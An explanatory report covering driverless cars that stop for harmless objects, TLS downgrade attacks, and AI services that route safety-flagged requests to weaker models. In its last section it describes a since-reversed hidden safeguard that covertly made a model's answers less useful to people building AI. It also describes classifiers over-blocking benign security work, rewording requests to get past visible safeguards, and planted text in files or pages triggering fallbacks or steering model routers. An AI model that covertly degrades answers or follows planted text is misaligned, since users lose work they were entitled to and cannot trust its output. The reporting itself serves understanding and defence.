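Wan and colleagues studied how driverless cars respond to objects that should not affect them, such as cardboard boxes beside the road. They tested behavioural planning, the part of the software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes, in two versions of Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and one version of Autoware. Both systems are open source.

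The team first wrote down when a car ought to keep going. For example, if every stationary object is outside the lane and no other road user is moving into it, the car should not stop:

IsSafeToDrive → ¬Stop

Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, places harmless objects around a simulated car and keeps changing them, favouring changes that bring the code closer to a decision to stop. It reports a flaw when the code breaks the rule. Starting from situations in which a flaw could be triggered, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find it. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

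PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware.

| What the car was doing | Harmless trigger | Flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | 2 | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | 1 | Emergency stop |
| Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road, or one leaving the intersection | 2 | Permanent or emergency stop |
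| Waiting at a stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | 1 | Permanent stop |
| Changing lanes | A car following behind | 1 | No lane change |
| Passing a vehicle that blocks the lane | An object off the road, or one in front of the blocking vehicle | 2 | Permanent stop |

The stop-sign flaw came from how Apollo yields to other traffic. Apollo keeps a list of vehicles and bicycles that reached the intersection first and waits for them to leave. It mistakenly put parked bicycles on the list, so the car would wait indefinitely.

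The lane-following flaw in Apollo came from the gap of 0.4 metres that the software kept from any stationary object. In a narrow lane of 2.7 metres with objects just outside both edges, this could leave as little as 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres of usable width. The software used a car width of 2.11 metres, so it treated an empty lane as blocked.

Wan and colleagues tested three of these flaws by running complete driving systems in a simulator. In the Autoware test, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there 30 minutes later, and the team confirmed from the code that it would never move. They also drove a real car by hand along a lane marked out in a car park and gave the sensor recordings to Autoware, which decided to stop in every frame. This shows that the flaw also occurs with real sensor data, although Autoware was not controlling the car. The team did not test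 any robotaxi company's private software, so these results don't show that a Waymo would stop for the same objects.

A car can also get stuck without any misleading object. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes a fault in how Apollo handles stop signs. The software puts a virtual wall at the sign, and only its stop-sign routine can remove the wall. If the car changes its route at the wrong moment, the software leaves that routine without removing the wall, and the car, which was right to stop, stays there permanently.

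### Obstacles that aren't there

An attacker can also interfere with the sensors. Many driverless cars use LiDAR, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, 2019) and Yahia, Alla and colleagues (*Seeing is Deceiving*, 2025) made LiDAR systems detect obstacles that weren't there. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) instead used a pattern on the road to mislead camera-based systems.

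| Study | Where the test took place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Simulation with Apollo and recorded driving data | Emergency braking in one scenario, and a car that stayed frozen in place in another |
| Yahia and colleagues | Real test vehicle running Autoware | Emergency braking for a phantom obstacle |
| *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* | Simulator only, with three research systems | Cars stopped and did not complete their routes |

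The test by Yahia and colleagues is the most realistic of these because a real vehicle braked, though it was an experimental vehicle rather than a commercial robotaxi. The camera attack failed when its designers did not adapt the pattern to the simulator's lighting, so it might not work in the changing light of a real street.

Recognising a phantom doesn't necessarily prevent the stop. *MirrorGuard* (2026) points out that a car may brake even if its detector labels the phantom only as "unknown", because the false measurements still mark that space as occupied. The paper proposes a defence that deletes these measurements so the car can keep driving. The defence has to be very accurate, since deleting the measurements of a real obstacle could cause a collision.

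### When hundreds of cars need help at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Nobody had attacked the cars, but the outage showed what can happen when one event triggers the same safety mode across a fleet.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. Waymo added these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but the requests came in fast enough to create a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

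Requests can pile up quickly when they arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose a company's assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 4. If an outage raises this to 15, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 30 minutes. Even if requests then fall back to 4 a minute, the backlog takes another 50 minutes to clear. These numbers are invented, but Waymo also appears to have been short of staff. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the outage zone during the day, while the company had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

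The stopped cars can also make the backlog worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that assistants might have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car's request separately.

Waymo's explanation of the cause has held up fairly well. Koopman also saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and blamed an "operational management failure", though he thought Waymo should have suspended service sooner. Waymo initially said much less about the harm. It attributed the gridlock mainly to the outage and said that pausing the service had kept its cars from obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told regulators in January 2026 that stalled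 cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

A city hearing in March produced more detail. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car in person. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes, about two for every car in the zone. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it operated per remote assistant.

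### What changed in 2026

Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage. Cars that have received this message don't need to contact an assistant at dark traffic lights, the company's director of product management said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

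These changes deal with one cause of mass stoppages, but others appeared later in the year. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic. On November 18, cars got stuck on flooded streets. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. Running fewer cars limits how many can get stuck, whatever the cause.

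California has also given companies more reason to clear stopped cars quickly. One law lets local authorities impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger support from operators from 2028 (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). Another, AB 1777, lets police cite the manufacturers of driverless cars for traffic violations and sets rules for keeping the cars out of emergency areas (Asperin, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, 2026).

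### Why less caution isn't a free remedy

Wan and colleagues attribute one of the nine flaws they found to a likely programming error, which a patch could fix. The other eight come from cautious settings or rules. If a car kept a smaller gap from roadside objects, it would get past the cardboard boxes, but it would also have less room for error beside every other object. The team suggests varying the gap with speed, since a slow car needs less space, but leaves the design to later research.

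Driverless cars can also fail to stop when they should. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because some had driven through construction zones. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026) in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Stopping wrongly and continuing wrongly can both cause harm, so neither always stopping nor always continuing is a safe default.

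Waymo's change for power cuts drops the confirmation check only when the company has separate evidence of an outage, so it is narrower than a general cut in caution. Even so, at some dark intersections the car now has to assess the scene without a person checking it before the car moves.

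## How TLS connections were forced onto weaker encryption

For years, when a secure connection failed, most web browsers tried again with weaker encryption. This kept old websites working, but anyone who could make the first attempt fail could force the browser to use the weaker encryption.

### How a browser and a server choose their encryption

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website whose address begins with "https". It replaced the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), and the versions, in order, are SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 to 1.3. Organisations update their software at different times, so most browsers and servers support more than one version.

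Each connection begins with a handshake. The browser, or client, sends the highest TLS version it supports and a list of cipher suites, which are sets of encryption methods. The server picks a version and a suite that both sides support. The two sides then create shared secret keys, and each ends the handshake with a "Finished" message containing a code computed from the keys and the earlier handshake messages. If an attacker has altered the browser's list, the codes won't match and the connection fails.

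If a browser offers TLS 1.2 to an old but correctly built server that supports only TLS 1.0, the server answers with TLS 1.0. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) explains that this negotiation normally gives both sides the latest version they have in common.

### A retry that an attacker can cause

Some old servers were built incorrectly and dropped the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number, instead of answering with a lower one. Browser makers couldn't fix other people's servers, so they added a workaround that Möller and colleagues call a "downgrade dance". If the first handshake failed, the browser tried again with a lower maximum version, and could continue down to SSL 3.0.

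A faulty server, a poor Wi-Fi signal and an attacker can all produce the same failed handshake. An attacker who controls part of the network between the browser and the server, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot, can therefore block every attempt that offers TLS and let the SSL 3.0 attempt through. The Finished messages don't reveal this because the attacker has not altered the successful handshake, in which the browser offered SSL 3.0 as its highest version. That handshake contains no record of the earlier failures. The user gets no warning because the page still loads over https, whereas Claude users are told when their request goes to a weaker model.

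Forcing the retry helps an attacker only if the older version has a weakness. On October 14, 2014, Google's *This POODLE bites* announced one in SSL 3.0, which nearly all browsers still supported even though it was nearly 18 years old.

SSL 3.0 offered two kinds of encryption. One, RC4, gradually leaks a secret that a browser sends over many connections. The other encrypts data in blocks and fills any space left at the end with padding. SSL 3.0 protects the message against tampering but leaves most of the padding unchecked. In the POODLE attack, the attacker exploits this by replacing a block of padding with a copy of an encrypted block that contains part of a secret. On average, the server accepts one in 256 of these altered messages, and each acceptance lets the attacker work out one byte of the secret.

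The secret might be a login cookie, a piece of data that keeps someone signed in to a website. An attacker who has the cookie can use the account without the password. The attacker must also make the victim's browser send many requests to the website, which a script on another web page can do.

Recovering a 16-byte cookie takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 requests on average. The number varies because each attempt depends on chance. The probability of recovering a given byte within n requests is:

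1 − (255/256)^n

The chance of success is about 63% after 256 requests and 95% after 766. A browser can send that many requests in the background while someone reads another page, so the attack was practical. Möller and colleagues experimented with a working version.

### Attacks that change the negotiation

In FREAK and Logjam, the attacker changes the browser's request during the handshake, without needing a retry, so that the server uses "export-grade" encryption. Bhargavan's *Protecting TLS from Legacy Crypto* dates the attacks to March and May 2015. Export-grade encryption dates from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and software makers added deliberately weak modes with 512-bit keys.

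The TLS designers had dropped these modes by 2000. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 25% of web servers still supported them when researchers found the attacks.

In FREAK, the browser requests ordinary RSA, an encryption method that is secure only if nobody can factor a very large number. The attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA, and the server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser did not request this kind of key and should reject it, but a bug made some browsers accept it. Browser makers could fix this in their own code.

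Logjam targets Diffie–Hellman, another method of creating shared keys, and exploits a flaw in TLS itself. The server signs the numbers it sends for the key exchange but not the name of the cipher suite. An attacker can therefore request the export-grade suite from the server and present the reply to the browser as ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The signature is genuine, and many browsers at the time accepted numbers of any size. The team that discovered Logjam found that, among the million most popular websites, 8.4% of those with HTTPS were vulnerable.

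The Finished messages cover the request that the attacker changed, so they should have exposed both attacks. But their codes depend on keys the two sides have just created. An attacker who can break those keys before the handshake times out can compute valid codes and hide the change. For Logjam, breaking the keys took about a minute per connection, after a week of preparation for a set of numbers that many servers shared.

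### Old protocols that still do harm

DROWN, which a team led by Nimrod Aviram announced in March 2016, decrypts TLS connections without downgrading them. The attacker records connections that use RSA to exchange keys, then sends altered pieces of them to a server that still supports SSL 2.0, a 1995 protocol that browsers had long abandoned. If that server has the same RSA key as the one used in the recorded connections, its responses help the attacker decrypt some of them. The team estimated the computing cost at $440 for a typical key.

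The attack can also go through a different server from the one the victim visited, if that server accepts SSL 2.0 and shares the same key. The team found that 17% of https servers supported SSL 2.0 themselves and another 16% shared a key with a server that did. A company that disabled SSL 2.0 on its website could therefore still be exposed through a forgotten mail server.

Email has an even weaker fallback, which is no encryption at all. Connections between mail servers start unencrypted, and the receiving server can offer to turn encryption on with a command called STARTTLS. If the offer doesn't arrive, the sending server usually delivers the message unencrypted, because its operator would rather deliver the mail than lose it. The offer travels without protection, so an attacker on the network can usually force this fallback by removing it.

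Zakir Durumeric and colleagues reported in 2015 that something on the network had removed or damaged the STARTTLS offer for 96% of messages from Tunisia to Gmail, and for more than 20% of messages from each of six other countries. The team couldn't tell how much of this was surveillance. Some security products also block STARTTLS so that they can inspect mail.

| Attack | Date | What the attacker does | Measured exposure |
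|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE | October 2014 | Makes handshakes fail until the browser tries SSL 3.0 | Nearly all browsers supported SSL 3.0 |
| FREAK | March 2015 | Changes a request to export-grade RSA | About 25% of web servers supported export-grade encryption |
| Logjam | May 2015 | Changes a request to export-grade Diffie–Hellman | 8.4% of popular https sites |
| DROWN | March 2016 | Uses a server's SSL 2.0 support to decrypt recorded TLS traffic | 33% of https servers |
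| Removing STARTTLS | Measured in 2015 | Deletes the offer of encryption | 96% of messages from Tunisia to Gmail |

Only the last row counts connections that lost their encryption. The others count software that attackers could have exploited, but don't show how often they did. FREAK also needed a vulnerable browser, so not every connection to an exposed server was at risk.

### A definition of downgrade resilience

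TLS is designed to let two computers use an older version when one of them supports nothing newer, so a definition of a downgrade attack has to distinguish this from a choice that an attacker has forced. Bhargavan and colleagues do so by comparing the result of a handshake with what the same two computers would have chosen without interference.

Let π be one side's session and π′ the matching session on the other side. Each has a configuration, cfg, which lists what it supports and prefers. The function Nego takes two configurations and returns the mode (the version and methods) that they produce when nobody interferes. DP holds for the pairs of configurations that the protocol is meant to protect. An attacker has downgraded session π if all three of these conditions hold:

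π.complete = true

DP(π.cfg, π′.cfg)

π.mode ≠ Nego(π.cfg, π′.cfg)

A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of causing this. The table applies the definition to a browser that supports TLS 1.2 and 1.3 and prefers 1.3, assuming DP holds.

| Server supports | What happens | Result | Downgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.3 | Nobody interferes | TLS 1.3 | No |
| 1.2 only | Nobody interferes | TLS 1.2 | No |
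| 1.2 and 1.3 | An attacker alters the browser's offer | TLS 1.2 | Yes |
| 1.2 and 1.3 | An attacker cuts the connection | No connection | No |

The last row follows from the first condition, because a session that never completes can't count as downgraded. A protocol can therefore satisfy the definition and still let an attacker deny service.

The definition also applies to one session at a time, so it does not count the fallback in POODLE as a downgrade. When a browser retries with SSL 3.0 as its highest version, the new session has a different configuration, and SSL 3.0 is the correct result for that configuration. To catch the attack, the browser has to carry some information from the failed attempt into the new one.

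Whether a protocol is downgrade secure depends largely on which configurations DP includes. Bhargavan and colleagues stated that if both sides enable an entirely insecure mode, cryptography offers no sound way to stop an attacker from moving them to it. They concluded that TLS versions up to 1.2 are not downgrade secure in general, because a client gets no protection when the server supports weak key exchange. They also found new downgrade weaknesses in IKEv2, which sets up connections for virtual private networks, and in ZRTP, which encrypts internet calls.

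### Repairs to the handshake

The fallback signal keeps the retry but labels it. Moeller and Langley (2015), in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*, define a special value that a browser adds to its list of cipher suites when it retries with a lower version. The server refuses the connection if the signal is present and:

V_server > V_client

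When a browser retries a failed handshake with a lower TLS version, it includes a signal marking the attempt as a fallback. The server refuses the connection if it supports a higher version than the browser offers in that attempt. Suppose both support TLS 1.2 and an attacker blocks the first handshake. The browser retries with TLS 1.1 and the signal, and the server refuses because it supports 1.2. If the server's highest version is TLS 1.1, the connection goes ahead. The Finished messages cover the signal, so the attacker can't delete it undetected unless they can break the keys in time.

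The browser and the server both need the update, because POODLE still works if both allow SSL 3.0 and either one lacks the signal. Moeller and Langley also allow a browser to leave the signal out while a new TLS version is being introduced, when failures are common and the previous version is still safe enough.

The signal can also cause connections to fail. If a brief network fault leads a browser to retry with a lower version, an updated server refuses the retry, and the browser has to try again with its highest version. The problem lasts longer when a website has updated only some of its servers. A browser may fail to connect to an old server, retry with a lower version, and reach an updated server that refuses the retry. Moeller and Langley advise operators to install the new software on every server before enabling the new TLS version.

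The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) first published TLS 1.3 in 2018, and the current standard is Rescorla (2026), *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*. Under TLS 1.3, a server that proves its identity with a certificate signs the whole handshake so far, including the browser's original list. An attacker who changes the list would have to forge that signature, and breaking the newly created keys doesn't help with this, so Logjam's trick of passing off one cipher suite as another fails.

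TLS 1.3 also gives browsers less reason to retry. Many servers reject unfamiliar version numbers, so a TLS 1.3 browser puts "1.2" in the old version field and lists the versions it supports in a separate extension. Older servers ignore the extension and answer normally.

These protections apply only to connections that use TLS 1.3, so an attacker could try to force an older version. Bhargavan and colleagues found that the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 allowed this. In two attacks, the attacker steered both sides to an older version, either by altering messages or by causing a retry, and could then use an attack such as Logjam. A third attack exploited the way the draft restarted its record of the handshake when the server asked for different key exchange data. The team and the designers of TLS 1.3 developed two repairs, which the next draft adopted. One keeps a continuous record of the handshake,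 and the other puts information about the highest version the server supports into the server's random value.

The server generates a 32-byte random value for each handshake. In the finished standard, a server that supports TLS 1.3 but is about to use TLS 1.2 must replace the last eight bytes of this value with a fixed marker. A TLS 1.3 browser that receives the marker ends the connection, because the marker shows that both sides could have used TLS 1.3. This check also detects forced retries, since the server adds the marker whenever it uses the older version.

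False positives are extremely unlikely. The standard has two markers, one for TLS 1.2 and one for older versions. A server without TLS 1.3 sends ordinary random bytes, and the chance that they match either marker is 2/2^64, or about 1 in 9 billion billion.

The marker works because TLS 1.2 servers usually sign the random value that contains it, so an attacker can't remove it unnoticed. Rescorla warns that it gives no protection with static RSA, an older form of key exchange in which the server doesn't sign that value. Server software must also set the marker correctly. A Mozilla bug report, since closed, describes a test in which a server omitted the marker when a client asked for TLS 1.0 or 1.1, although the standard at the time required it in both cases.

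None of these repairs stops an attacker from breaking a connection. If an attacker changes a single byte of the handshake, both sides will correctly end the connection. This adds little to the attacker's power to deny service, since anyone who can alter traffic can usually block it too. But the risk of a downgrade returns if the software responds to the failure by retrying with weaker encryption. Rescorla's standard therefore advises against retrying with older versions.

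TLS 1.3 lets a returning browser send some data before the handshake finishes. Older servers can't process this early data, which is a common cause of failed connections. The standard allows the browser to retry after such a failure by disabling only the early data, and it should keep TLS 1.3 enabled.

### Strict policies and the removal of old versions

Fixes to TLS can't protect a browser that never starts a TLS connection. Someone who types a web address without "https" may first reach the unencrypted version of the site, which redirects the browser to the encrypted one. An attacker can block the redirect and keep the user on the unencrypted version.

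HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) lets a website tell browsers to use only encrypted connections for a set period. The browser stores this instruction and refuses to load the site without encryption. HSTS can't protect the first visit, because the browser has no instruction yet. Browser makers partly fix this by including a list of sites that require encryption. If an attacker interferes with a connection to a site on the list, the user gets an error page.

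The most reliable fix is to remove the weak option. Google stopped Chrome from falling back to SSL 3.0 in November 2014, a month after the POODLE announcement, and disabled SSL 3.0 by default in January 2015. Mozilla disabled SSL 3.0 in Firefox in December 2014. The current TLS standard forbids software from negotiating SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 or TLS 1.1, but still permits TLS 1.2.

Removing a protocol version cuts off anyone who can't upgrade, such as owners of old devices that support nothing newer. It also doesn't fix the same mistake in other code. In December 2014, researchers found that some servers also failed to check padding properly in TLS. About 10% of servers were vulnerable to this variant of POODLE, which needed no downgrade.

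*A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) describes a design for protecting cloud data that removes the choice of methods entirely. It has one method of exchanging keys and one method of encrypting data, so an attacker has nothing weaker to force it onto. This suits a system in which one organisation controls all the software. On the open internet, a choice of methods has been useful because operators could respond to attacks such as Logjam by turning off the weak ones. Bhargavan and colleagues add that when a protocol offers too little choice, application developers tend to build their own fallbacks, such as the downgrade dance.

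### Downgrades since TLS 1.3

Terrapin, an attack that Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk published in December 2023, affects Secure Shell (SSH), the protocol administrators use to control remote computers. SSH numbers its messages so each side can detect a missing one. The attacker inserts a harmless message before encryption starts, which shifts the count by one, and then deletes the first encrypted message. The numbers match again, so neither side detects the loss.

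The deleted message can be the one that announces optional security features. Without it, the two sides may use weaker methods to authenticate the user or omit a defence that hides the timing of keystrokes. The connection stays encrypted, so the harm is much smaller than with POODLE. However, 77% of SSH servers on the internet supported an encryption mode that the attack could exploit. The fix resets the count when encryption starts and rejects unexpected messages before then, but it works only if both the client and the server have it.

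Seven years earlier, Bhargavan and colleagues had proved that SSH is downgrade secure under certain conditions, including that the client also signs the handshake. Terrapin doesn't contradict their proof, which covers the messages that determine the main encryption methods. It deletes a later message, so a connection can lose the features negotiated there even when the choice of encryption methods is protected.

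Most of the new work concerns quantum computers. A large enough one could break the RSA and Diffie–Hellman methods in wide use today, so developers are adding "post-quantum" methods designed to resist it. During the transition, many systems will support both kinds, which gives attackers a new weak option to force connections onto. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) describes the basic attack on two devices that support a hybrid method, which combines an older key exchange with a post-quantum one. The attacker deletes the hybrid method from the devices' lists of supported methods so that they use the older one alone.

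TLS 1.3 protects hybrid methods from downgrade because the signed record of the handshake includes the lists of supported methods. Other protocols may lack this protection. *Post-Quantum Migration of Wi-Fi Key Establishment* (2026) examines Wi-Fi networks, which advertise their features in unprotected broadcasts. An attacker can remove the post-quantum option from a broadcast, record the connection that follows and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. The paper's proposed design can detect the change, but only after the two sides have created their keys. A device can prevent the downgrade on a first connection only if it already knows that the network supports the stronger method.

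An attacker with a quantum computer could defeat even TLS 1.3's protection against downgrades. That protection depends on the server's signature, and the attacker could forge one made with an older method. The attacker could then impersonate a website that has a post-quantum certificate by presenting a forged older certificate, which browsers would still accept because some websites haven't upgraded.

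*PQC Continuity* (Sheffer and Reddy, 2026) proposes a remedy modelled on HSTS. A server promises to keep using post-quantum certificates for a set time, perhaps a year, and the browser stores the promise and rejects older types of certificate until the promise expires. The IETF has not adopted the draft as a standard. In a presentation to the IETF, Sheffer and Reddy called the proposal "a mitigation, not a complete fix", and like HSTS it doesn't protect the first connection.

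A stored promise can also lock people out of a website. If the site has to return to an older certificate before the promise expires, browsers that still have the promise will refuse to connect. The site can cancel the promise, but a browser receives the cancellation only when it next connects successfully, which requires the site to have a working post-quantum certificate. Sheffer and Reddy therefore advise operators to start with promises that last about a day.

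## AI services that fall back to a weaker model

Some AI services pass a request from a highly capable model to a less capable one if a safety classifier flags it, so the user still gets an answer. Browsers used to have a similar fallback. When a TLS connection failed, they retried with weaker encryption so that the page would still load.

### How a request moves from one model to another

Anthropic built this kind of switching into Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company argued that an answer from its next-best model, then Claude Opus 4.8, was far better for the user than a refusal. The switch withholds only the stronger model's extra ability in subjects where Anthropic considers that ability dangerous.

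When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, the app reruns it on a less capable model in the same conversation. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it.

The subject determines which model takes over. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

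| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both helpful and harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Building the most advanced language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No classifier for this |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | May switch | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 doesn't switch to a weaker model for biology requests, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that worry the company most. Its biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8.

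The last row covers distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. Anthropic originally sent these requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. For software that uses Claude, Anthropic now recommends no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning and advises developers to change the prompt instead.

Two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also have classifiers. Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5. Anthropic's servers have no automatic fallback for Haiku 5.5, so developers have to set one up in their own software.

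The classifiers can also flag ordinary work. Anthropic divides cybersecurity tasks into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Building ransomware is prohibited, while debugging, reading logs and taking malware apart to study it are benign. The two groups in between cover tasks that could help either attackers or defenders. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to allow many requests in the lower-risk group, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but it blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. The same margin sometimes catches benign work.

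The weaker model has safeguards of its own, and if they flag the request too, the user gets a refusal.

### Content the user did not type

Anthropic's help pages for both the Fable and Opus models say that content the user didn't type can cause a fallback. The classifiers check files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services, such as a company's document store.

This may let people other than the user trigger the switch. Suppose a user asks Fable 5.1 to summarise ten web pages, and one of them contains a detailed discussion of toxicology. If the classifier flags that page, Opus 5 summarises all ten, even though the other nine were harmless and the user never asked about toxicology.

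As with the weapons text in malware, the page could trigger the classifier even if the model ignored any instructions in it. Anthropic's help pages give no figure for how often content the user didn't type causes a fallback, and no explanation of how much weight the classifiers give to the user's question.

Finding what caused a switch to the weaker model can be difficult. A refusal usually includes a category, but none of the fields that Anthropic documents identifies the passage responsible. Someone who has given Claude a folder of 50 files may have to remove them one by one to find the cause.

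AI agents are probably more exposed than chatbots because they read many files and pages during a task. However, a downgrade doesn't always affect the whole task. When Claude Code divides work among several agents, only the agent that receives a refusal moves to Opus, while the others stay on Fable 5 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

### How long the switch lasts

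In the Claude apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user selects the stronger one again. If a file triggers a switch on the third turn of a 20-turn conversation and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model writes 18 of the 20 replies. As with the refusal test string, switching back may not help while the flagged material remains in the conversation.

When developers use Claude in their own software through its API, however, a flagged request to Fable 5 normally ends in a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. Developers have to set one up for every request, and Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as a "retry" button often send requests without it. The same application may therefore answer a flagged request with a weaker model in one place and refuse it in another.

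After a conversation falls back to the weaker model, Anthropic's servers send its later requests directly to that model for about an hour. This avoids repeated attempts on the stronger model that the classifier would probably decline. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, so a request may go to the stronger model again at any time.

When one model declines a request and another takes over, the response contains a marker at that point. The later replies have no marker because their requests went directly to the weaker model, so no model declined them. Software that looks only for the marker would record the first reply from the weaker model and miss the rest, although every response names the model that wrote it.

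A fallback can also become a denial of service when too many requests need it at once. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal. Suppose a company sends 1,000 requests a minute, 50 of which normally fall back, and arranges fallback capacity for 100. If a document shared by many of its users then causes 300 requests a minute to fall back, 200 of them are refused.

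### How OpenAI handles flagged requests

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has also switched models over cybersecurity concerns. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in April 2026, when a classifier found strong signs of suspicious activity, Codex sent the entire request to GPT-5.2, a model with less cybersecurity ability, and notified the user.

OpenAI's current support page for verified security professionals describes similar responses. According to OpenAI, its safety systems may block, slow or reroute a request, and a message may tell the user that a fallback model has taken over. Users approved for looser safeguards can still encounter these measures.

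When a request needs extra safety checks, OpenAI may let the user choose between waiting and retrying with a faster model that may be less capable. In JFrog's malware test, Google's Gemini refused through its API instead of switching models.

Some services also use model routers, which choose a model for each request, mainly to save money. Researchers have shown that text added to a request can manipulate this choice too.

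### The dispute over invisible safeguards

Fable 5 originally had one safeguard that took effect without any notice to users. It applied to requests for help with building the most advanced language models, including work on the computer systems used to train them. The model still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers less useful.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs ("steering vectors"), and making small changes to the model through extra training. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

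The average understates the effect on those organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have altered 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Companies that build AI models probably send many more requests than average, so the true share may have been lower, but it would still have been far above 0.03%.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because helping other developers build powerful models could speed up AI development without ensuring that those models had adequate safeguards. Many critics objected to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened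 the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but called the original approach a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff", though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the change on June 11.

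Anthropic had weighed openness against how easily people could probe the safeguard. Someone trying to get past a visible safeguard can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. The classifier therefore has to recognise many variations, which takes time to develop and causes more false positives. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could make it narrower and release it sooner. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* quotes a further statement from the company warning that the change would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

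The same trade-off applies to someone who wants to cause a false positive. A visible notice lets an attacker test on their own account whether a text triggers the switch, but it also alerts the victim. If the hidden safeguard had checked files and web pages as the visible ones do, planted text could have made a victim's answers worse without any notice, and the victim might have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

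### How often requests fall back

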